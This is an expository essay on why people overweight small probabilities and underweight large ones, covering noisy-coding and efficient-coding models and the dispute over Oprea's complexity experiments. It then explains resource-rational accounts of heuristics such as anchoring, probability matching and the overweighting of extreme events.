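The weights people give to probabilities form an inverse S when plotted against the true probabilities, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. A noisy signal in the brain can produce this curve, much as a noisy estimate of a future reward can produce hyperbolic discounting. In both cases, the best guess combines the noisy signal with what the person expects. With probabilities, the result also depends on where along the scale the signal is most precise. Most of the disagreement is about why it should be most precise near 0 and 1.

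### Why the best estimate can be biased

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, describe the process in two steps. In the first step, encoding, a probability p produces a signal

m = F(p) + ε

where F is an increasing function that gives each probability a position on an internal scale, and ε is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In the second step, decoding, the brain combines the signal with the person's prior beliefs about which probabilities they will meet. The estimate is the average value of p given the signal and the prior:

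p̂ = E[p | m]

No other rule that uses the same signal has a smaller expected squared error.

The true probabilities average 14% across all the occasions on which a person arrives at one of these estimates and it is 14%. But if the true probability stays at 10% and only the noise varies, the estimates need not average 10%.

Suppose someone only encounters chances of 10% and 30%, equally often, and their signal identifies the right one 80% of the time. After a "low" signal the best estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, and after a "high" signal it is 26%. These estimates average 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 26% = 16.4% when the true chance is 10%, and 23.6% when it is 30%. The person could remove this bias toward the middle by answering 3.3% after a low signal and 36.7% after a high one, but wrong signals would then cause much larger errors, and their mean squared error would rise from 64 to 178 squared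 percentage points.

### Three sources of bias

The steeper F is at p, the more the signals for nearby probabilities differ. Tong and colleagues measure encoding precision by √J(p) = F′(p)/σ, where J is a standard statistical quantity called Fisher information. They prove that, when the noise is small, the average bias is approximately

Bias(p) ≈ A₁ · sign(0.5 − p)/√J(p) + (1 − A₂) · d/dp [1/J(p)] + (1 − A₃) · [1/J(p)] · d/dp [log prior(p)]

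The three A's are positive and depend on p and σ. They shrink towards zero as p moves away from 0 or 1, so the first term matters near those two values and the other two terms matter elsewhere.

The first term is regression from the boundaries. No probability lies below 0, so someone who is unsure about a probability close to 0 has more room to err upwards than downwards. The second is repulsion from precisely encoded regions. A signal could have come from a wider range of probabilities on the less precisely encoded side, so the best estimate leans towards that side. The third is attraction to likely values, which grows stronger as the signal becomes less precise.

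A common choice for F is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for which the precision is 1/(σp(1 − p)). With σ = 0.5, one standard deviation of noise corresponds to about 12.5 percentage points at p = 50%, 4.5 points at 10% and half a point at 1%. This scale runs to infinity in both directions, so there is no boundary term. If the prior is also flat, the third term disappears and leaves only repulsion:

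Bias(p) ≈ 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

At p = 0.1 this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.036. It is zero at 0.5 and −0.036 at 0.9, and it is greatest at about 0.21 and 0.79, where it reaches 0.048 in size. A person with this encoding treats a 10% chance of $25 as though it were a 13.6% chance, and so values it at $3.40 instead of $2.50. (The exact figure, without the small-noise approximation, is about 13.5%.)

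The size of the distortion depends on the prior. With a prior proportional to p(1 − p), which gives more weight to middling probabilities, the bias at 10% rises to 0.054. With a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to extreme probabilities and must be cut off just short of 0 and 1, the bias falls to 0.018. The curve keeps its inverse S shape in both cases.

Tong and colleagues also infer the encoding from the weighting curve. If precision were uniform, there would be no repulsion, and the bias would come mainly from the boundaries. It would then be large near 0 and 1, where the standard weighting curves have almost no distortion. They conclude that an inverse S implies U-shaped precision, highest at the two ends. This conclusion depends on the distortion vanishing at the ends, but some rival models allow a jump there, so that people give even the tiniest chance a noticeable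 weight.

U-shaped precision is also plausible, because people judge many quantities by ratio. Under this regularity, known as Weber's law, 10 and 20 seem about as far apart as 100 and 200. If someone looking at black and white dots encodes the number of each colour on a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two signals is the log-odds of the proportion, so the proportion is encoded with U-shaped precision. Adding a small constant to each count keeps the precision finite at proportions of 0 and 1.

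### What efficient coding adds

So far the model assumes only optimal decoding, which means making the best use of whatever signal arrives. Efficient coding is the further claim that the brain devotes most of its limited precision to the probabilities a person meets most often. In its strict form, √J(p) is proportional to the prior. Someone who mostly meets chances near 50% should then find it easier to tell 50% from 51% than someone who mostly meets long shots.

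Uniform precision and strict efficient coding make opposite predictions about common values. Suppose precision is proportional to the prior raised to some power a. Away from the boundaries, repulsion and attraction then combine into a single term with the same sign as (1 − 2a) times the slope of the prior. Estimates therefore move towards common values under uniform precision (a = 0) and away from them under strict efficient coding (a = 1), where repulsion is twice as strong as attraction. An experimenter can test strict efficient coding by making some probabilities common and seeing which way people's estimates move.

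### What fits people's judgments and choices

Tong and colleagues first reanalysed judgments by 86 people who briefly saw arrays of 200 to 600 black and white dots and estimated the percentage of one colour. Each person made 330 to 800 judgments. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 200 points and estimated the prior and the precision at each point, assuming only that both were smooth. The estimated precision peaked sharply near 0 and 1, and most of the fitted bias came from repulsion. A version with uniform precision fitted badly near the ends of the scale, and forcing precision to match the prior also made the fit substantially worse.

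Tong and colleagues then repeated the analysis on two datasets of choices about gambles. In the first, 75 of the same people had priced 165 gambles by choosing repeatedly between each gamble and sure amounts. In the second, 153 people had made 187,150 choices between pairs of gambles. The estimated precision was U-shaped in both. In all three tasks, the version of the model that left both the prior and the precision free predicted held-out data better than the alternatives. For the gambles, those alternatives included fixed weighting curves.

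The held-out predictions are more trustworthy than the paper's other measure of fit, AICc, which is meant to penalise models for having more parameters. The formula in the paper's appendix divides by n − k − 1, where n is a person's number of trials and k is the number of parameters. The most flexible model has 406 parameters by the paper's count, but nobody in the pricing task did more than 330 trials, so the divisor is negative. For someone with 330 trials, the penalty instead improves that model's score by about 3,480 points. The same problem affects the 24 people who made only 330 dot judgments.

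The fitted priors are also hard to interpret. In the dot task, the prior has a sharp peak at 50%, which helps the model explain why people's answers vary less there than on either side. But for 75 of the 86 people, six of the eleven proportions they saw were at most 10% or at least 90%. The prior therefore can't simply come from what they saw, and it may partly reflect a habit of answering "half". In the pricing task, the fitted prior also has a single peak, while in the choice task it is U-shaped for both gains and losses. Fitting a different prior to each task can make a wide range of behaviour look like optimal decoding, so a test is more informative when the experimenter controls which probabilities people see.

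Tong and colleagues ran such a test with 26 new people, who again estimated proportions of dots. This time the proportions clustered around two values, equally far above and below 50%. People's estimates moved towards these two values, as a flexible prior predicts and strict efficient coding does not. The prior the researchers recovered had two peaks in the right places for most people, while the precision they recovered was still U-shaped.

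The comparison of model fits in this experiment is less secure. When the researchers treated people's answers as continuous, the free model beat the efficient-coding model in 98.1% of bootstrap samples, each made by redrawing the 26 people at random. When they sorted the answers into narrow bins instead, the free model fitted worst of all, which they can't fully explain. They report that under both methods the prior tracked the two clusters and the encoding was U-shaped. The direction people's estimates moved is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on which model fits best.

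This result contradicts the strict claim that precision always matches current expectations. Efficient coding could still work more slowly, with precision adapted to the probabilities a person has encountered over a lifetime and changing little during an experiment of less than two hours. This slower version can explain the inverse S only if extreme probabilities are common in ordinary life.

### Do people expect extreme probabilities?

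Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, give the most developed account of probability weighting as efficient coding. In their model, n units each switch on or off, and the brain's signal is the number that are on. A unit switches on with probability

θ(p) = sin²(π · C(p)/2)

where C(p) is the share of the person's prior that lies below p. This rule maximises the mutual information between the probability and the signal, which is the amount that the signal reveals about which probability occurred. It makes precision proportional to the prior.

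The model produces an inverse S if the prior is U-shaped and the encoding takes that prior into account. It doesn't if the prior is flat, or if the encoding ignores a U-shaped prior. Frydman and Jin cite work by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown, who found that English phrases for probability mostly describe very high or very low chances. Frydman and Jin also observe that experiments on weighting tend to use many extreme probabilities.

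Their first experiment tested directly for U-shaped precision. On the main trials, 800 people judged which of two fractions was larger, and the fractions always differed by two percentage points. People were right 72.3% of the time when both fractions lay between 0.2 and 0.8. When both lay outside that range, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher and people answered about a tenth of a second sooner. This supports a shallow U. If noisy log-odds encoding were the only source of error, 72% accuracy in the middle would imply roughly 90% near the ends. But people comparing fractions under time pressure also make other mistakes, which could hide some of the difference.

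Frydman and Jin's second experiment changed which probabilities people expected to see. Six hundred people each valued thirty lotteries that paid $25 with probability p. The first 24 lotteries accustomed them to one range of probabilities, and the last six tested the effect. When the test probabilities lay between 38% and 62%, people accustomed to that range raised their valuations by $0.26 for each extra percentage point, while people accustomed to extreme probabilities raised theirs by only $0.17. The expected value rises by $0.25 per point. A 2025 revision of the paper reports a larger difference, $0.30 versus $0.18.

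The revision also reports people's stated expectations, which fit poorly with the original explanation of the inverse S. At the start, the average person expected intermediate probabilities more than extreme ones. After fifteen lotteries, people's expectations had moved towards the probabilities they had just seen, and people whose expectations put more weight on a range were more sensitive to differences within it. The revised model replaces the U-shaped long-run prior with a flat one, for simplicity. The newer results are therefore good evidence that expectations change the weighting curve, but much weaker evidence that efficient coding gives the curve its usual shape.

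The conflict between this experiment and the one with two clusters of dots is also unresolved. Frydman and Jin found that people became more sensitive to differences among common probabilities, while Tong and colleagues found that estimates were drawn towards common proportions, which makes people less sensitive to differences around them. The tasks differed, since Frydman and Jin asked people to value lotteries with stated probabilities and Tong and colleagues asked them to estimate visual proportions. People in the lottery experiment may also have spread their answers along the response slider to distinguish the lotteries, which would steepen their valuations even if they encoded the probabilities no more precisely.

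### The curve depends on the objective

Several theories derive probability weighting from optimisation, but they differ in what is optimised. In one model, only the decoding is optimal. The brain minimises squared error given an encoding and a prior, and Tong and colleagues, who proposed the model, estimate both from behaviour.

Hang Zhang, Xiangjuan Ren and Laurence Maloney published the bounded log-odds model in 2020. It starts by converting a probability to log-odds and cutting off values beyond an upper and a lower limit. It then fits what remains onto an internal scale of fixed length. Next it pulls the result towards an anchor, and the pull is strongest near p = 0.5, where uncertainty about a proportion is greatest. If Λ(p) is the position on the internal scale and Λ₀ is the anchor, the combined value is

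ω · Λ(p) + (1 − ω) · Λ₀, where ω = 1/(1 + κV(p)) and V(p) is proportional to p(1 − p)

The parameter κ sets how strong the pull is. Noise affects this combined value before it is turned back into a probability.

Zhang, Ren and Maloney found that people's distortions came close to maximising mutual information within the limits of the scale. Their model adapts to the range of probabilities in a task but not to how often each one occurs. A wider range leaves less of the scale for each difference, which should flatten the weighting curve. They found that pattern across twelve earlier studies, though it was only a correlation.

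Tong and colleagues show that, without the cut-offs, this model has almost the same average bias as optimal decoding of log-odds with a single-peaked prior. The two therefore can't be distinguished by fitting a weighting curve, but they can be by measuring the spread of people's answers. The bounded log-odds model predicts the most variation near 50%, whereas people's dot estimates varied less there than on either side.

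Frydman and Jin checked what would happen if the brain chose its encoding to maximise earnings in their second experiment, rather than the information transmitted. In that experiment, a person stated a value for a lottery and the computer drew a sum at random between $0 and $25. The person received the sum if it was at least the stated value, and otherwise played the lottery. Under this rule, a risk-neutral person who values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.50 instead of $2.50 loses only two cents on average. Maximising earnings amounts to minimising the squared error in the stated value. With this goal and the same U-shaped prior, the inverse S disappeared.

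To minimise squared error with this model's limited total precision, the brain should make precision proportional to the cube root of the prior when noise is small. The power a is then 1/3, so the factor (1 − 2a) in the formula for bias is positive and estimates move towards common values. If extreme probabilities are common, the brain therefore underestimates small probabilities, except close to the boundaries. Maximising information instead sets a to 1, which reverses the bias. Common probabilities are then easy to tell apart even if the estimates of them are biased, so a person could rank long shots very well and still pay too much for all of them.

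In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) derive the inverse S as a correction for an error that arises in choosing between options, similar to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose two options are each worth $10, and noise makes each one look like $8 or $12 with equal chance. At least one will look like $12 three times out of four, so if a person picks the better-looking option, it will look like $11 on average. Perception that is unbiased for each option separately therefore overvalues the chosen one. Steiner and Stewart show that the best perception corrects for this by overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones.

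In a related model, Netzer, Robson, Steiner and Pavel Kocourek study what happens as the noise becomes very small. The distortion of choices disappears if the person fully understands the problem, but some distortion remains, however small the noise, if they think the problem is simpler than it is. Kocourek and his coauthors also predict that time pressure should strengthen people's attitudes to risk.

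The claim that probability weighting is optimal is therefore incomplete without a stated objective. Steiner and Stewart's objective is the closest to what a gambler wants, but the correction is useful only if the noise is already there. In other theories, similar curves arise because people favour extreme outcomes when they sample the possibilities.

### Described and experienced probabilities

An inverse S might also reflect a preference. A person could know exactly what 10% means and still want to give it extra weight, like the lottery-ticket buyer who enjoys the draw. Frydman and Jin acknowledge that their data don't rule this out. They also point out that someone who has just read "10%" on a screen could presumably repeat it correctly, which is a problem for their own account. They suggest the error enters when the person retrieves the number to work out a value, but they haven't tested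 this.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found that people's probability weights were more distorted when a lottery was presented in a more complicated way, in several stages. If weighting were only a preference for some probabilities over others, it shouldn't depend on how complicated the description is or how people learn the probabilities.

How people learn the probabilities can reverse the pattern. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave one group written descriptions of gambles and let a second group sample outcomes from the same gambles as often as they liked before making one real choice. One problem offered 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32. Of the people who read the description, 48% took the gamble, compared with only 20% of those who sampled. Another problem offered 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, and 36% of readers took the gamble,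 compared with 88% of samplers. In both problems the samplers chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the readers did.

Much of this reversal comes from small samples. People typically drew about fifteen times in total, or seven or eight times from each option. After seven draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning, a person has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of having seen no wins. Someone who has seen no wins doesn't know that a prize of 32 exists, so we can't infer from their refusal of the gamble how they weight a known 10% chance.

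In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig analysed more than 70,000 choices from experiments of this kind. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between description and experience, but some of it remained even when people had seen representative samples. People also seemed to weight probabilities differently in the two conditions when one option was safe.

The remaining gap is evidence against a single taste for all rare events. A noisy-coding account can allow for the gap, because people may encode a printed percentage and a remembered series of outcomes with different precision. But this counts as an explanation only if someone measures each precision separately and shows that the two predict the difference in choices.

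### Weighting without risk

If weighting is a taste for risk, it should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by pairing ordinary lotteries with riskless "mirrors". If a lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, its mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. The mirror presents the money in separate pieces so that it looks like the lottery. Anyone who works out the sum should value the mirror at $2.50, whatever their attitude to risk.

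Oprea found that people overvalued mirrors of small-probability lotteries and undervalued mirrors of large-probability ones, often by as much as the lotteries. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also showed stronger probability weighting in the lotteries. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in dealing with complexity. Enke, Graeber and Oprea similarly found hyperbolic discounting in tasks without delay.

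The critics attribute most of this to confusion about the experiment. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and noted that 75% of his subjects made errors on the comprehension questions. These subjects also violated dominance (for example, by valuing a plainly better option less) 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors at their expected value, but they still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

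Random answers can produce an inverse S in the averages even if nobody weights probabilities. Suppose that three quarters of people value a mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. For a mirror worth $2.50, the average answer is 0.75 × $2.50 + 0.25 × $12.50 = $5. For one worth $22.50, the average is $20. The guesses pull both averages towards the middle, as regression from the boundaries would, but the median answer is correct in both cases. If the same people guess in both tasks, their guessing will also make errors on mirrors correlate with apparent weighting in lotteries, as Banki and colleagues also argue.

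This is partly why the argument turned to medians and averages. In a published reply, Oprea says that excluding the people who failed the comprehension questions changes behaviour far less than the medians suggest. He reports that the remaining errors on mirrors still lean strongly in the usual direction, by about three to one on average, and objects that the median hides this. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defends the median against Oprea's charge that it is unstable and unrepresentative.

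An imbalance in the errors doesn't by itself show that people were weighting anything. In the example above, nine out of ten random guesses about the $2.50 mirror are too high, because nine tenths of the possible answers lie above $2.50. Oprea would need to show that, at each probability, the imbalance is larger than guessing would produce, or that the people who caused it were doing something more systematic than guessing.

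The dispute is also about what the lottery results mean. Oprea says he did not set out to reject prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour, but to ask what it describes. His critics' analysis suggests that people who understand both lotteries and mirrors treat them differently, which counts against the idea that weighting in lotteries is just bad arithmetic. But it doesn't show that the weighting reflects those people's preferences. Anyone can calculate the correct value of a mirror, but people can't calculate how much a 10% chance is worth to them, so someone could value a mirror exactly and still rely on a noisy sense of probability when valuing a lottery.

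An experiment combining Oprea's design with Frydman and Jin's could help to separate these possibilities and to decide whether a value learner should discard the curve. It would include only people who value mirrors correctly, and would accustom them to different ranges of probability before they valued the same lotteries. If their valuations still depended on the earlier lotteries, neither a fixed taste nor a misunderstanding of the task would easily explain their weighting.

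## When is a heuristic the best use of limited computation?

Even someone who knows the exact odds needs time to work out what to do. A person choosing a pension could compare funds for weeks, but at some point further comparison would improve the choice too little to justify the time. Resource rationality expresses this tradeoff as a formula, from which researchers can derive the best shortcut for a task and then check whether people use it.

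### The formula and where its terms come from

Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a single decision as

h* = argmax over h in H_B of ( E[u(result) | h, s₀, env, B] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | h, s₀, env, B] )

The best procedure, h*, is the one for which the expected utility of the result most exceeds the expected cost of running it.

H_B is the set of procedures that the person's brain, B, can run. Lieder and Griffiths suppose, for example, that people can count and recall memories but can't simply apply Bayes' theorem, and that each operation takes a certain amount of time. Psychologists can measure some of these abilities and times in simpler tasks, but much of this is assumption. A theorist who leaves out something people can do may call people's second-best procedure optimal.

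The person's starting point, s₀, is what they have observed and what they already believe. The environment, env, determines how often each procedure leads to each result. Experimenters can control both fairly well, and they usually take the utility of the result, u, to be the money or points they pay out. Outside the laboratory nobody knows u in advance, and a value learner is trying to infer it.

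The cost of a procedure depends on how long it takes (t_h), the mental resources it uses or blocks (ρ), and what the person could have gained by using those resources for something else (λ). λ is the hardest to determine. An experimenter can set it by charging for time. Otherwise, researchers often estimate it from the same behaviour they want to explain, which is open to the objection that some cost will fit any behaviour.

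Lieder and Griffiths also give a more lenient version, in which a heuristic only has to be the best one given the information about the environment that experience and evolution have supplied. Under this version, a person can be rational in using a poor procedure if nothing has shown them that it is poor.

### How many mental samples are worth taking

Suppose a person chooses between two options by imagining how they would turn out. Each imagined trial, or sample, favours the better option with probability 0.7, and the person goes with the majority. A correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. One sample gives the right answer 70% of the time. With three samples, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441.

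| Samples | Accuracy | Net value at 0.03 per sample | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.05 per sample if a correct choice is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.650 | 1.350 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.634 | 1.418 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.687 | 0.587 | 1.424 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.664 | 0.524 | 1.398 |

With a penalty of 0.03 per sample, three samples are best. If the penalty is 0.05, the person should take only one sample, even though they will be wrong 30% of the time. Going from one sample to three adds 0.084 to accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per sample is less than 0.042. Doubling the value of a correct choice doubles the benefit of each extra sample but doesn't change the penalty, so at 0.05 the best number of samples rises from one to five.

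These answers assume that the person fixes the number of samples in advance. Someone who could stop as soon as two samples agreed would still be right 78.4% of the time but would need only 2.42 samples on average. After subtracting 0.05 per sample, this is worth 0.663, compared with 0.650 for a single sample. So a single sample is best only for someone who can't stop partway through, and a researcher who hadn't thought of the stopping rule would have called a single sample optimal for everyone.

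Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many samples would earn the most over a long series of choices, when time spent on one choice delays the next. As Lieder and Griffiths report the result, a single sample is best if carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as simulating it. This gives a possible explanation of probability matching, a habit that psychologists have long observed in people and other animals. If one option pays off 70% of the time and the other pays off the rest of the time, people tend to choose the first on about 70% of occasions. They are then right 58% of the time, whereas they would be right 70% of the time if they always chose it. A person who imagines one outcome and acts on it will match in exactly this way. As the money at stake rises, people move from matching towards always choosing the better option, as the theory predicts. (Someone who has already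 noticed which option pays off more often needs no samples at all, so the explanation works only if people don't have that summary to hand.)

By the same standard, people sometimes think for too long. In some perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, people can earn more per second by deciding faster and accepting more errors. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen compared people with the stopping rule that earns the most and concluded that people gather too much evidence. The need to save time can't justify this deviation, because it is a reason to stop sooner.

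### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

In the voting example, stopping early only makes choices less reliable, but it produces a systematic bias when each step of thinking starts from where the last one ended. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. They proposed that people start from an initial number, called the anchor, and adjust it too little.

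In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) asks whether adjusting too little from an anchor could be the best use of limited time. His model uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a statistical method for sampling from complicated probability distributions. A person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to their estimate. If the new estimate is more plausible given what they know, they accept it. If it is less plausible, they accept it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current estimate.

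Suppose an American estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjusting in steps. Suppose also that their knowledge of altitude makes 160°F the most plausible answer, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. They first consider moving to 200, which is more plausible than 212, so they accept the move. If they next consider going back up to 210, which is only 32% as plausible as 200, they accept that move 32% of the time. After many steps they will have visited each value in proportion to its plausibility, and the starting point will no longer matter. Until then, the estimate leans towards the starting point, or anchor. Statisticians call this early period burn-in, and *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) points out that a person could make reasonably accurate decisions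 long before it ends.

If a is the anchor and x is the correct value, the average estimate after t steps is roughly

r^t · a + (1 − r^t) · x

where r, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the bias that survives each step. The best number of steps minimises the expected error plus γt, where γ is the cost of the time that one step takes. The bias shrinks by a constant proportion, so each step removes less of it than the last, but every step costs the same.

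In the Everest example, suppose r is 0.8, so each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias, and suppose the time for a step matters as much as 2 degrees of error. If bias is the only error that counts, another step is worthwhile as long as it removes more than 2 degrees of bias. The person should therefore stop after eight steps, with an average estimate of about 169°F. If time matters twice as much, they should stop after five steps, at about 177°F. Both estimates are too high, but removing the rest of the bias would take more time than the added accuracy justifies.

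Lieder's model fixes the number of steps in advance, at the level that works best on average across the questions a person faces. If people instead chose the best number of steps for each anchor, as in the Everest example, they would continue until the bias fell below the same threshold, and distant anchors would bias their answers hardly more than near ones. With a fixed number of steps, the remaining bias is proportional to the anchor's distance from the correct value. In experiments, bias does grow with distance, but moving an already absurd anchor further out adds less bias than moving a realistic one out by the same amount. The simple formula above doesn't predict this levelling off, though Lieder reports that simulations of the full model reproduce the effect of extreme anchors.

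In the model, people can tell which of two answers is more plausible but can't go straight to the most plausible one. This assumption is reasonable when an answer depends on many considerations, and less reasonable when someone has a single clear belief about a quantity. Lieder argues that any method of gradual improvement with diminishing returns would leave a similar bias, and he does not claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm.

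Lieder used the model to simulate ten findings from the anchoring literature. Some of them, such as that people adjust less under time pressure or after drinking alcohol, would follow from almost any theory in which adjustment takes effort. The findings about incentives are a harder test. Paying people for accuracy increased their adjustment from anchors they had thought of themselves, such as 212°F when estimating the boiling point of water on Everest, but usually not from anchors provided by an experimenter. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich concluded that there must be two different mechanisms. Joseph Simmons and colleagues then found that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor if people know which direction to adjust in. A single mechanism can explain these results. People who know that water boils at a lower temperature on Everest will accept mostly downward steps, so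 extra steps bring their estimate closer to the correct value. Without knowing whether an anchor is too high or too low, they will take extra steps in both directions, and these largely cancel out.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) then tested the theory in two new experiments. They varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors, and let people refine their estimates for as long as they wished. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they or the experimenter had supplied the anchor. The result for anchors supplied by the experimenter is more informative, because Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had earlier found that time pressure did not change the effect of these anchors. They had explained the effect by a different process, in which the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. The new experiments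 show that people respond to both penalties in the right direction, but it is harder to establish whether they stop at the best step, because nobody can count the steps.

The theory also justifies only the adjustment, not the choice of anchor. Lieder defends the anchor by arguing that, in ordinary conversation, a person who asks whether something costs more than $400 probably has a reason for mentioning $400. That is a good reason to start from a number in a question, but it has nothing to do with the effort of thinking, and it doesn't apply to a number from a wheel of fortune. People who could see that the wheel was random would have done better, with no extra effort, to start from a rough guess of their own.

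### Rare disasters and long shots

An anchor distorts a single estimate, but decisions under risk often require a person to average over many possible outcomes, and the difficulty is choosing which ones to think about. People often behave as though events such as terrorist attacks were far more common than they are. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) opens with a survey in which 38% of Americans said they were less likely to travel overseas because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

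A person with little time might estimate an action's expected utility by imagining a few outcomes, drawn according to their real probabilities, and averaging their utilities. This works badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. Suppose someone can pay $5 to insure a $1,000 parcel that has a 1% chance of getting lost. Going without insurance saves them $5 in 99 cases out of 100 and leaves them $995 worse off in the other, for an average loss of $5, so they should buy it. But if they imagine nine deliveries, each with a 1% chance of loss, there is a 91% chance that they will imagine no losses and decide not to insure.

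Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, propose that people use a version of importance sampling. In this statistical technique, a researcher deliberately samples the cases that matter most and then gives each one less weight, to make up for having sampled it too often. In their model, called utility-weighted sampling, the probability of imagining an outcome o is

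q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is its true probability and ū is the average utility of past events. The correction weights each imagined outcome by p(o)/q(o), which is proportional to 1/|u(o) − ū|. An outcome's distance from average therefore cancels out of its contribution, and all that remains is whether it was better or worse than average. To decide between taking an action and leaving things as they are, the person just has to count whether they imagined more good outcomes or more bad ones.

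If insuring is the reference point in the parcel example, ū is zero. The loss gets a weight of 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 and the saving gets 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the person imagines the loss 67% of the time. If they imagine nine deliveries and follow the majority, they buy the insurance 86% of the time, compared with 9% for someone who samples at the true frequencies.

The same method makes people too willing to buy lottery tickets. For a $2 ticket with a 1% chance of $100, the weights are 0.98 for the win and 1.98 for the loss, so the person imagines winning a third of the time. If they act on a single imagined draw, they buy this bad ticket 33% of the time, and after nine imagined draws they still buy it 14% of the time. Someone who sampled at the true frequencies would buy it 1% of the time after one draw. The method is best on average for someone who has time for only a few samples, but it isn't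 best for every gamble.

The model predicts that people will overestimate how common an event is in proportion to how extreme they find it. Lieder's *Précis* compares people's average estimates for a range of events with how extreme they rated each one, and reports that relative overestimation rose with extremity. It also reports that the same equation accounts for twelve further patterns in memory, learning and choices between gambles. But news coverage could also explain the frequency result. Newspapers report extreme events more often than ordinary ones, so even a person who sampled their memories without bias would overestimate extreme events. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment in which people see every event at a known frequency.

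It is also unclear whether the sampling itself saves any effort. To calculate q(o) for each outcome, a person needs its probability and utility, which are enough to compute the expected utility directly. For a lottery with two printed outcomes, this takes one multiplication. The theory therefore needs a way to produce the right samples with little computation, and memory might provide one if people already remember extreme events better. This makes the theory more convincing for decisions that draw on memory, such as whether to travel abroad, than for the described gambles that researchers have mostly used to measure probability weighting.

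### Deriving the best strategy before looking at people

With anchoring and extreme events, researchers started from a known bias and looked for a computation that would justify it. Researchers can also compute the best strategy for a new task first and then see what people do. This approach treats thinking as a series of moves. At each point the person knows certain things and can either perform another mental operation, which takes time or effort, or stop and act on the best option found so far. A computer can then search for the best strategy, as it would for a board game.

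Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths applied this to choices among seven bets, whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People clicked to reveal the hidden payoffs one at a time. When one colour was much more likely than the rest and the stakes were low, the search found a strategy that psychologists hadn't described before. The person checks the bets one by one, looking only at the payoff for the most likely colour, and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. Lieder calls this strategy SAT-TTB because it combines satisficing with Take-The-Best, a heuristic that chooses using only the most important attribute.

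One of Lieder's examples shows roughly where "high enough" comes from. Looking at a payoff costs the equivalent of $0.01, and the highest possible payoff is $0.25. Suppose the most likely colour is certain to come up and payoffs are spread evenly between zero and $0.25. If the best payoff so far is z, one more look improves it by (0.25 − z)²/0.50 on average. That is worth more than the $0.01 cost when z is below about $0.18, so the person should settle for anything above that. For the actual task, with its own spread of payoffs and some chance of other colours, the search gave a threshold of about $0.16.

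People used SAT-TTB very often in the environments where it was the best strategy, and the method correctly predicted the most common heuristic in each of four environments. This is stronger evidence than a fit to a known bias, because nobody knew about the strategy until the calculation produced it. Even so, people in these gambling tasks fell at least 12% short of the best achievable result after subtracting the cost of looking, as mentioned earlier. In a later, much larger comparison covering many more kinds of risky choice, Krueger and colleagues found that people adapted their strategies to the environment and generally made good use of their effort, but did not always take full advantage of the environment's structure.

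Frederick Callaway, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues studied planning in a similar way, by having people move a spider through a web with 16 hidden rewards. Each reward was equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, and people could take any of eight routes of three moves. Before moving, they could click to reveal rewards, starting near the spider and working outwards, but each click meant a three-second wait. Half the time, the first click reveals a gain of 5 or 10 points, and the person can go that way. Otherwise, they can go another way, where the expected reward is zero. The first click is therefore worth (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points, and someone who would give up more than that to avoid the wait shouldn't plan at all.

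A person who revealed everything would average about 17.6 points per trial. People revealed less, and they earned 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks. They earned 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. If both comparisons hold the number of clicks constant, people captured about 84% of the advantage available from choosing clicks well. The share of their total shortfall explained by the cost of clicking depends on how much they earned. For example, someone who averaged 12 points would have fallen 5.6 points short of the maximum, losing 4.7 by stopping early and 0.9 by clicking in the wrong places.

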